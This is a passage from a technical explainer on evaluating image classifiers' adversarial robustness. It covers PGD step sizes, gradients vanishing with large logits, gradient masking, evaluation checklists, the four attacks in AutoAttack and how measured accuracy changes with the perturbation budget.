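At the first step, successive gradients pointed in much more similar directions in the network trained at 0.1 (an average cosine similarity of 0.758, against 0.198), yet this network collapsed at the larger budget. Similarity between successive gradients is therefore a poor sign of how robust a network is. The study used only one dataset and a network with two convolutional layers, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

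### A fixed step size and an early plateau

Standard PGD uses the same step size throughout. If the step is too large, the image jumps back and forth across a peak, as pixel 3 does in the worked example. If it is too small, the search may run out of steps before making much progress. The best size depends on the network, so an evaluator has to search for it. For their comparisons in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried six sizes from $\epsilon/75$ to $\epsilon$ on several models and chose $\epsilon/10$ for $l_\infty$ and $\epsilon/4$ for $l_2$. That paper introduced FAB, a minimum-norm attack with no step size to choose.

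In the paper that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on four robust networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, with seven step sizes from $\epsilon/100$ to $2\epsilon$. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except at extremely small step sizes, which gave no better final results. A variant that adjusts its own step size reached a higher loss on all four networks, so standard PGD had levelled off below the maximum.

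The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number and checking whether the attack finds more errors. They expect attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although they cite a case that needed a million. The doubling test catches a search that ended too soon, but misses one that is stuck on a plateau, where extra steps make no difference.

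The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. Across 43 models trained for $l_\infty$ robustness, the PGD version that most often did best left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy loss, and 50.42% when the loss was the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one. On some individual models the gap was far larger, often because of numerical rounding.

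### When the gradient disappears

In terms of the logits $s_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, \nabla_x (s_i - s_y)$$

Each wrong class adds to the gradient a direction that would raise its logit relative to the correct one, weighted by the probability the model gives that wrong class. If the model is very confident in the correct class, all these weights are tiny. This would do no harm in exact arithmetic, since PGD uses only the gradient's direction, but a computer's limited precision can round the weights to zero.

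If three classes have the logits (5, 3, 1) and the first is correct, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the loss is 0.143. The two wrong classes enter the gradient with weights 0.117 and 0.016, which gives PGD a usable direction.

Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives (5000, 3000, 1000). This doesn't change their order for this or any other image, so the classifier makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples as before. But the probability of the second class is now about $e^{-2000}$, or $10^{-869}$, which is far below the smallest positive number in single precision, about $10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores the probabilities as 1, 0 and 0. Every term in the gradient is then zero, as is its sign, so PGD stays at its starting point.

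With less extreme logits, PGD still moves, but its direction can be distorted. If the correct class's logit exceeds that of its only serious rival by 20, the rival's probability is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Single precision can store that number but not one that close to 1, so the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit then vanishes, while the part that would raise the rival's remains.

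Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect of scale in the FAB paper. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that its designers had trained with a new loss function, at an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They ran PGD with cross-entropy on the original network and again after dividing its logits by a million:

| Logits | PGD, step $\epsilon/10$ | PGD, step $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2% | 90.2% |
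| Divided by 1,000,000 | 12.9% | 2.5% |

Rescaling and a larger step together cut the measured robust accuracy from 90.2% to 2.5% without changing the classifier's decisions. The larger step made no difference on the original network, where the gradient had vanished, but it lowered accuracy by another ten points once rescaling had restored the gradient. FAB, which uses differences between logits and gives the same result at any scale, reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any tuning. The network's designers knew that cross-entropy attacks worked badly on it and had instead reported 31.4%, using PGD on their own loss, but this was still far too high.

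In a similar test in the AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein divided the logits of another CIFAR-10 model by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Choosing step sizes automatically did not make up for the missing gradient. With cross-entropy loss, the unscaled model still had 79.67% accuracy under this attack, close to its 81.30% on unaltered images. The full AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

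Dividing the logits by a fixed number requires the evaluator to guess that number. One method instead divides them by the gap between the two highest logits, recalculated at every step. In the example above, both (5, 3, 1) and (5000, 3000, 1000) become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This scales the gap to 1, a value chosen because it worked well in practice. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) build on this method in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They derive a scale that minimises the largest possible relative error from rounding, and report stronger attacks with it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. AutoAttack uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which is also unaffected by the logits' scale.

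Yu and colleagues regard rounding errors as a fundamental reason why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. Rounding errors can't be the only reason, because the mismatch between high loss and wrong answers that Robey and colleagues described would remain even with unlimited precision.

### Gradient masking

Oversized logits are one cause of gradient masking, in which a model still makes errors but its gradients no longer help an attacker find them. Some defences are designed in a way that makes masking unavoidable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven depended on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the attack limits specified for each defence.

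Some defences make the gradient wrong or nonexistent. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. Other defences clean up an image and return something close to the original, so for these they computed the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial examples.

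Other defences add randomness, such as by resizing the image by a random amount before classifying it, so a gradient from one random draw may be useless for the next. Attackers can average the gradient over many draws to find a change to the image that works for most of them. The random-resizing defence's designers had dismissed a large attack of this kind as "computationally impossible", but it reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

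A third group of defences passes the image through a very long computation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to move a suspicious image towards more typical ones. Attacks also succeeded against this group by replacing the difficult part with a simple approximation when calculating gradients.

| Defence | Dataset | Designers' figure | After the new attack |
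|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one that a GAN can produce. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under attack. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their robustness below what their designers had claimed. One of them, from Mądry's team, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

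Masking can also weaken a defence that would otherwise work. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and so had not learned to resist a stronger one.

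These are all adaptive attacks, meaning they are designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents more of them, against thirteen defences.

### Warning signs

An evaluator can often detect a failed attack without knowing the true robust accuracy, because some results are impossible or very unlikely if the attack works properly. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes these checks, most of which Athalye and colleagues had already listed a year earlier:

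| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| FGSM finds more errors than PGD | Many steps should do better than one, so PGD is probably stuck |
| A black-box attack finds more errors than a white-box one | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and more |
| Random sampling finds errors that PGD misses | A search that follows useful gradients should beat guessing |
| Twice as many steps find more errors | The search had not finished |
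| A larger budget does not find more errors | Every change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one |

The last check extends to very large budgets, at which any working attack should succeed on every image.

Thermometer encoding failed the black-box test in its designers' own results. Adversarial examples generated on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. An evaluator should also compare attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can cause more errors overall and still miss some that a black-box attack finds.

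The checklist also includes checking that the attack code works. The evaluator can run the attack on the same network without the defence, where it should succeed easily. If the defence is random, the evaluator can fix the random choices and try again. An attack that still fails is probably faulty, since randomness no longer explains the result. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it, because the network may have adapted to that attack specifically.

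No single check is enough. On the network where PGD measured 90.2% accuracy, comparing one step with many would have missed the problem, and so would doubling the steps, because a zero gradient disables both FGSM and PGD. The black-box check does reveal it. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the network's accuracy fell to 35.82%.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their list, and that following the list without thinking may do more harm than good. A year later, Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a reliable procedure that didn't need tuning for every new defence.

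## AutoAttack: four attacks run with fixed settings

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in 2020 to fill this gap. It runs four attacks with the same settings for every model, so the evaluator supplies only the classifier, the test images, the norm and the budget $\epsilon$. They recommended it as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. The other two already existed and work differently, so a defence that stops PGD may not stop them.

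| Attack | Goal | What it uses | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Highest cross-entropy loss within $\epsilon$ | Gradients | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD-T | Highest targeted DLR loss within $\epsilon$ | Gradients | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| FAB-T | Smallest change that causes an error | Gradients | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Lowest lead for the correct class within $\epsilon$ | Class scores only | One run of up to 5,000 queries |

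A query means sending one image to the model and reading its scores. The "T" marks a targeted attack, which aims each run at a different wrong class.

### Auto-PGD: a step size that adjusts itself

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with very large steps and halves them when progress slows. For an $l_\infty$ budget, each update has two parts:

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

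$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\Big)$$

The top line is an ordinary PGD step of size $\eta$. The bottom line moves three quarters of the way to the point that step reached and adds a quarter of the previous move. This added part, called momentum, stops the search from reversing completely whenever the gradient changes sign.

The step size $\eta$ starts at $2\epsilon$, the full width of a pixel's permitted range, so the PGD step moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.10$ and a pixel has just moved down by 0.04, back to its original value. If the gradient now points up, the step would take the pixel 0.20 above the original, and the projection cuts this to 0.10. With momentum, the pixel ends up $0.75 \times 0.10 - 0.25 \times 0.04 = 0.065$ above the original.

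APGD reviews its step size at checkpoints that depend only on the length of the run. The first comes after 22% of the steps. Each later gap is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six. In a run of 100 steps, the gaps are therefore 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 steps, which puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

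- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

At step 22, for example, the step size is halved unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The condition on the highest loss detects a search that is cycling. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and then falls back to where it began on the fourth, 75% of the steps raise it but the search makes no progress.

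Each time APGD halves its step size, it restarts from the best image it has found, because small steps explore only the area around their starting point. Seven halvings bring the step size down to $\epsilon/64$. A longer run keeps its large steps for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for $l_\infty$ robustness, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. The average gain was small. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best. APGD's practical advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to find the right step size for each model. It did worse mainly on models with masked gradients, where PGD with a fixed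 step of $2\epsilon$ worked best. Croce and Hein suggest that steps this large turn PGD into a kind of informed random search.

### The difference of logits ratio loss

Choosing the step size automatically doesn't help if the gradient has rounded to zero, as it can with cross-entropy loss and large logits. The margin between the best wrong logit and the correct one is less fragile, but it still grows with the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble there too. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale by dividing one gap between logits by another:

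$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{s_y - \max_{i \neq y} s_i}{s_{\pi_1} - s_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $s_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit and $s_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. Take the logits (5, 3, 1) again, with the first class correct:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{5 - 3}{5 - 1} = -0.5$$

Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives $-2000/4000$, which is still −0.5, and the gradient with respect to the image doesn't change either. With cross-entropy, the same rescaling reduced the gradient to zero. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither loss.

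The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies an image correctly, and it is positive only when the model is wrong. For example, logits of (3, 5, 1) give a loss of +0.5 if the first class is the correct one. The loss needs at least three classes because its formula uses the third-highest logit. With two classes, the denominator could only be the same gap between logits as the numerator, so every correctly classified image would have a loss of exactly −1. An attacker would then have no direction to follow, because small changes to the image would not change the loss.

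The targeted version aims for a particular wrong class $t$ and has a different denominator:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = -\frac{s_y - s_t}{s_{\pi_1} - (s_{\pi_3} + s_{\pi_4})/2}$$

This form needs at least four classes. With the original denominator, the loss would always be −1 when the target had the third-highest logit. For logits of (5, 3, 1, 0) and the third class as target, the original denominator gives $-4/4 = -1$, while the new one gives $-4/4.5$, or about −0.89, which changes with the logits.

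APGD-T uses this loss against the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, but ImageNet has 999. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with an untargeted attack that had five restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which is similar but has 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models. For one of these models, it was 35.93% instead of 48.41%. On most MNIST models the untargeted attack did better than the targeted runs, but Square Attack was stronger than both.

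DLR was also a safer choice than the margin loss. On individual models, attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using DLR did, and never more than five points lower.

### FAB: the nearest point on the decision boundary

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack is a minimum-norm attack, so it looks for the smallest change that causes an error. AutoAttack counts it as a success if that change is no larger than $\epsilon$.

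For a linear classifier, a formula gives the closest image at which the answer changes. A neural network isn't linear, so FAB approximates it by a linear function around the current image, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and then makes a new approximation from there. The estimated distance from the current image to the boundary between the correct class $y$ and a wrong class $l$ is

$$\frac{|s_l - s_y|}{\lVert \nabla_x s_l - \nabla_x s_y \rVert_q}$$

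with $q = 1$ for an $l_\infty$ budget and $q = 2$ for an $l_2$ budget. Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the top and bottom equally, which is why FAB isn't affected by their scale. Each iteration of the attack, as Croce and Hein describe it, goes as follows:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image, and work out the approximate boundary.
2. Find the point on this boundary closest to the current image, and the point on it closest to the original image. Both points must have valid pixel values.
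3. Take a weighted average of the two points, which pulls the search towards the original, and overshoot the boundary slightly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the point closest to the original got at most 10% of the weight, and the overshoot was 5%.
4. If the model now gives a wrong answer, save the image if it is the closest one so far, and move 10% of the way back to the original.

After the last iteration, FAB takes three more steps along the line between its best adversarial example and the original input to look for a closer adversarial example.

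The three-pixel classifier from the PGD example shows the method at work. The lead of the correct class was

$$2 - 3x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 + 4\max(0,\; 0.5x_1 + x_3 - 0.6)$$

and the original image was (0.50, 0.05, 0.30), with a lead of 0.30. To keep the numbers simple, leave out the overshoot.

**Iteration 1.** The slopes are −3, +2 and −1, so the estimated $l_\infty$ distance to the boundary is $0.30/(3+2+1) = 0.05$. Moving each pixel by that much gives (0.55, 0, 0.35). The lead is now 0.10, not the zero a linear classifier would give, because the last term is now nonzero.

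**Iteration 2.** The slopes are now −1, +2 and +3. Pixel 2 is at 0 and can't go lower, so the other two must each move by $0.10/(1+3) = 0.025$. The closest boundary point to the current image is (0.575, 0, 0.325), which is 0.075 from the original. The closest boundary point to the original is (0.517, 0.033, 0.283). A weighted average of the two points, with 10% of the weight on the second, is (0.569, 0.003, 0.321). The lead there is zero, and the point is 0.069 from the original.

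A lead of zero is a tie, which the overshoot would turn into an error. The adversarial example that PGD found for this image was 0.10 away, but the smallest change that brings the lead to zero is 0.06, so later iterations can still reduce the distance. FAB limits the pull towards the original because the approximation can fail. At (0.517, 0.033, 0.283), for example, the last term is off, so the true lead is 0.23.

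FAB needs three passes through the network per iteration, compared with two for PGD. In return, one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget, since the evaluator only has to count how many of the changes it found fit within each $\epsilon$. Croce and Hein compared the two attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, at five budgets per norm and with 100 restarts each:

| Norm | Average robust accuracy, PGD | Average robust accuracy, FAB |
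|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ | 46.07% | 45.47% |
| $l_2$ | 44.94% | 35.57% |
| $l_1$ | 49.51% | 29.46% |

One of the six models had masked gradients in $l_1$ and $l_2$, which increased the gap, but FAB still had the best results on most measures when those tests were excluded. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD was slightly better than FAB in $l_\infty$ (26.91% against 27.83%) and $l_2$ (31.75% against 33.24%).

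The original FAB compares the boundaries of all the wrong classes at every iteration. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, computing so many gradients takes too much time and memory. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that considers one wrong class per run, and again runs it once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. A run succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, even if it isn't the target.

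### Square Attack: random search without gradients

Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the model's class scores, so defences that hide or distort gradients have no direct effect on it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based it on random search, a method from the 1960s that proposes random changes and keeps those that help. For an $l_\infty$ budget it works like this:

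1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each of the three colour values up or down by $\epsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose a random direction and set the change across the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.
3. Send the new image to the model. Keep it if the lead of the correct class over its best rival has fallen, and otherwise go back to the previous image.
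4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model makes a mistake or the queries run out.

Clipping keeps the pixel values valid. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as APGD's steps do. AutoAttack starts with squares that cover 80% of the image and halves their area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, the sides of the squares shrink from 29 pixels to 4.

Square Attack can beat attacks that use gradients, even though it searches at random and random noise is a very weak test of robustness. Unlike a noise test, which starts again from the original image each time, it builds each attempt on earlier successful changes. It also keeps nearly every pixel value at one end of its permitted range, so it always uses almost the whole perturbation budget.

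Square Attack uses square patches because many image classifiers begin by sliding small filters over the image, and a patch influences a filter most when it covers the filter completely. A 6 × 6 patch completely covers a 3 × 3 filter in 16 positions, while a 3 × 12 patch with the same area does so in 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, the shape closest to a square covers the filter in the most positions.

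They also measured how much each part of the design matters, using a standard ImageNet network, a budget of 0.05 and 1,000 test images. Every version fooled the network on all the images that it had classified correctly, but the number of queries varied widely:

| Shape of each change | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, one direction per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
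| Rectangle, one direction per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square, separate direction for every pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square, one direction per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square, one direction per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

On another network, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were often enough.

Square Attack uses a different method under an $l_2$ limit, because a larger change in one part of the image leaves less for the rest. It picks two square windows and removes the existing change from one so that it can make a larger change in the other.

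Square Attack is most useful where gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Mądry's MNIST network, which was trained to resist $l_\infty$ changes, against $l_2$ changes of up to 2.0. The network kept 59.8% accuracy under PGD with 100 restarts but only 16.7% under a single run of Square Attack with up to 10,000 queries, a clear sign of gradient masking.

### How AutoAttack combines the results

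As with repeated runs of PGD, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combined accuracy is often lower than the accuracy under any single attack. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, one CIFAR-10 network had 59.09% accuracy against APGD-CE, 33.61% against APGD-T, 31.19% against FAB-T, 64.22% against Square Attack and 29.35% against all four combined. FAB-T was the strongest single attack, and the other three broke a further 1.84% of the test images.

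The rule also saves time. Once one attack makes the model misclassify an image, later attacks cannot change the result for that image, so an evaluator who wants only the combined score can skip them.

### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same image. Most came from recent papers at leading conferences. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the figure that the model's designers had obtained with PGD, using 180 restarts of 200 steps, which needed much more computation than AutoAttack.

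Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, so small differences may not mean much. The large ones are a different matter. Three CIFAR-10 networks show how the four attacks contributed, with an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255 or, for the network by Xiao and others, the nearly identical 0.031:

| Network | Published | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
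| Mądry and others | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Xiao and others | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang and others | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

On Mądry's adversarially trained network, the robust accuracies measured with the three gradient-based attacks are within half a percentage point of each other, and Square Attack is clearly weaker. This pattern is typical of CIFAR-10 networks without masked gradients.

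In the network by Xiao and others, each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the output can jump in ways the gradient doesn't predict. FAB-T found no adversarial examples, so its 79.28% is the accuracy on unaltered images. Only Square Attack came close to the combined result, and even that result overstated the network's robustness. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%.

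The huge logits that disabled PGD on the network by Pang and others also disabled APGD-CE. The two gradient-based attacks that don't depend on the logits' scale each reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

Every component failed badly on at least one model, with the partial exception of APGD-T. The right-hand column below gives the largest gap between the robust accuracy an attack left and that left by the best of the four on the same model:

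| Attack | Models with a figure below the published one (of 49) | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD-T | 45 | 12 points |
| FAB-T | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 89 points |

Croce and Hein report that Square Attack's largest shortfall was 70 points, but their additional results include a network that kept 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.01% under APGD-T, a gap of more than 88 points. Square Attack's 17 successes include all nine MNIST models, and it was usually the strongest attack on that dataset.

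AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 93.96% for one MNIST model, which is at most 0.64 percentage points above the true value. The model's designers had trained it to be easy to verify, and they proved that it withstands every permitted change on at least 93.32% of the test images.

### Randomised defences

A randomised defence can classify the same image differently on different runs, so an attack may succeed once by chance. Croce and Hein adapted the suite for such defences. At each step, APGD uses the average of 20 gradients computed at the same image. Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the model, and it stops after 1,000 iterations to limit the extra computation. Both APGD attacks are untargeted and are run once each.

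The evaluation left out FAB for most of these defences because FAB returns images right on the decision boundary, where a slight random variation can make the answer correct again. FAB was tested on a defence called JEM, where it was much weaker than APGD.

For each image, the researchers kept the adversarial example that the model misclassified most often in five runs, then averaged the model's accuracy over those runs. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them. The robust accuracy of one defence combined with adversarial training fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. Six of the nine tests covered versions of JEM at two perturbation budgets.

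APGD-CE was the strongest attack on randomized defenses, although it had one of the worst failures on deterministic models. Croce and Hein explain that maximizing cross-entropy loss keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class even after the model misclassifies the input. This moves the input farther past the decision boundary, so the error is more likely to persist on the next random draw.

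### Cost and shortened versions

Most of AutoAttack's cost comes from the images that survive. For such an image, the standard settings require roughly this many passes through the network, where a forward pass computes the scores and a backward pass computes a gradient:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 | 100 |
| APGD-T | 900 | 900 |
| FAB-T | 1,800 | 900 |
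| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 7,800 | 1,900 |

A 20-step PGD run without restarts needs only 20 forward and 20 backward passes. Croce and Hein described the amount of computation AutoAttack needs as manageable and said it was similar to the average for the original evaluations of the defences they tested. Many researchers find that it takes a lot of computation with today's larger models.

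AutoAttack is still the usual standard, including on the RobustBench leaderboard. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast adversarial training methods, uses it alongside PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps. But a result labelled "AutoAttack" doesn't always come from the full procedure. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports running all four attacks on 1,024 validation images per model. *DRIFT* (2025) describes its setup as the standard configuration but lists 40 steps instead of the standard 100.

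To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) left out FAB, reduced the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The scores were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. Wang argues that this doesn't affect comparisons, because every model in the study was tested with the same settings.

That argument is safe for large differences but weaker for small ones. Wang's method replaces a network's final layer with a classifier based on distances, and on CIFAR-100 it raised the robust accuracy of two leading models by 0.4 and 0.8 points. An accuracy of about 43% on 2,500 test images has a standard error of one point, although testing the original and modified networks on the same images makes the difference between them more precise. The new classifier also makes the network's output change abruptly, as Wang acknowledges,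 so a shortened attack could miss more errors on the modified network than on the original. Wang tried to address this by attacking smoother stand-in models and running Square Attack on the modified network itself.

Whether FAB and Square Attack are worth running depends on the model. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) ran the full suite on adversarially trained networks and found that neither attack broke any image that the two APGD attacks had missed. Pan used only the APGD attacks for preliminary tests, where the results differed from the full suite's by at most 0.02 points, and used the full suite for the main results.

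The 2020 evaluation shows the same pattern for its most robust CIFAR-10 network, where APGD-T left 59.54% accuracy and the full suite 59.53%. On the network by Xiao and others, however, APGD-T left 32.34% and the full suite 18.50%. An evaluator can't know in advance how much further the full suite will lower a new defence's accuracy, so it is sensible to follow Pan in using a short version during development and all four attacks for the published figure.

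Cutting the number of steps too far is riskier. Pan also studied a failure in which a network suddenly loses its robustness during training but still resists the one-step attack used to train it. During one such collapse, robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD showed that the network had lost most of its robustness.

A more efficient attack could reduce computation without shortening the search. *SDM* (2026) presents a single attack that came within 0.25% of AutoAttack's average performance using 15–20% of the computation. When it replaced APGD in the suite, with FAB and Square Attack unchanged, the combination was 0.41% stronger than the original.

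## How attack strength depends on the perturbation budget epsilon

An attacker with a larger budget can still make every change that a smaller budget allows. For two budgets $\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2$ in the same norm,

$$\{\delta : \lVert \delta \rVert \leq \epsilon_1\} \subset \{\delta : \lVert \delta \rVert \leq \epsilon_2\}$$

so an image that isn't robust at $\epsilon_1$ can't be robust at $\epsilon_2$. True robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at $\epsilon = 0$. From there it can stay level or fall, but it can never rise.

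The fall can be steep. JEM-0 is a CIFAR-10 network whose designers trained it to model images as well as to classify them. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it at two $l_\infty$ budgets and compared the results with estimates taken from the designers' own tables:

| Budget | Designers' evaluation | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 92.82% |
| 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% |
| 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% |

At an epsilon of 4/255, the attack made the network misclassify 54% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Increasing epsilon to 8/255 made it misclassify 85% of the remaining images. The designers' evaluation overstated accuracy by about 8 points at 4/255 and 13 points at 8/255. An ordinary attack would have been enough to reveal the overstatement, since *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) reports 6.11% accuracy for JEM at 8/255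 with 20 steps of PGD.

### When measured accuracy rises or barely falls

Measured accuracy can rise with the budget if the attack is weak. FGSM, for example, always moves by the full $\epsilon$, so a larger budget produces a different image, which may be less likely to fool the classifier. We can show this with the three-pixel classifier from the PGD example by lowering its constant from 2 to 1.85, which shrinks every lead by 0.15. A negative lead means a wrong answer.

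| $\epsilon$ | Lead after FGSM | Lowest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.125 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.375 |

FGSM fools this classifier at epsilon = 0.05, fails at 0.10 and achieves nothing at 0.15, even though the best possible attack gets stronger as epsilon grows. An evaluator can correct the curve of accuracy against epsilon by counting each success at all larger budgets too, since the same perturbation is still allowed. It helps to check the uncorrected curve first, because a rise in accuracy reveals a problem that the correction hides.

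*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reports an adversarially trained network whose accuracy rises from 0.74 on unaltered images to 0.78 at a budget of 1/255. Accuracy can't rise this way if both figures cover the same images and the attacker may leave an image unchanged. The rise could come from using different samples of images for the two measurements, or from attack code that returns its last image instead of its most harmful one.

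Accuracy that falls very slowly as epsilon grows also needs an explanation. *DRIFT* first tests its defence with a version of PGD that does not account for how the defence works. Accuracy falls only from 76.13% at 2/255 to 58.62% at 20/255. The paper treats these figures as upper bounds and uses adaptive attacks for a stricter test.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that varying $\epsilon$ between 2/255 and 32/255 had almost no effect on attacks against classifiers of medical images. Across this range, white-box attacks on vision transformers succeeded 99.5% to 100% of the time, and black-box attacks on convolutional networks 75.5% to 79.0%. The paper concludes that success and perturbation size are different dimensions of an attack. A simpler explanation for the transformer results is that 2/255 was already enough to fool the models on nearly every image, and accuracy falls at smaller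 budgets. This doesn't explain the black-box attacks, which still failed on about a fifth of images after a sixteenfold increase in budget, probably because they didn't use the larger budget well.

### The exact effect on a linear classifier

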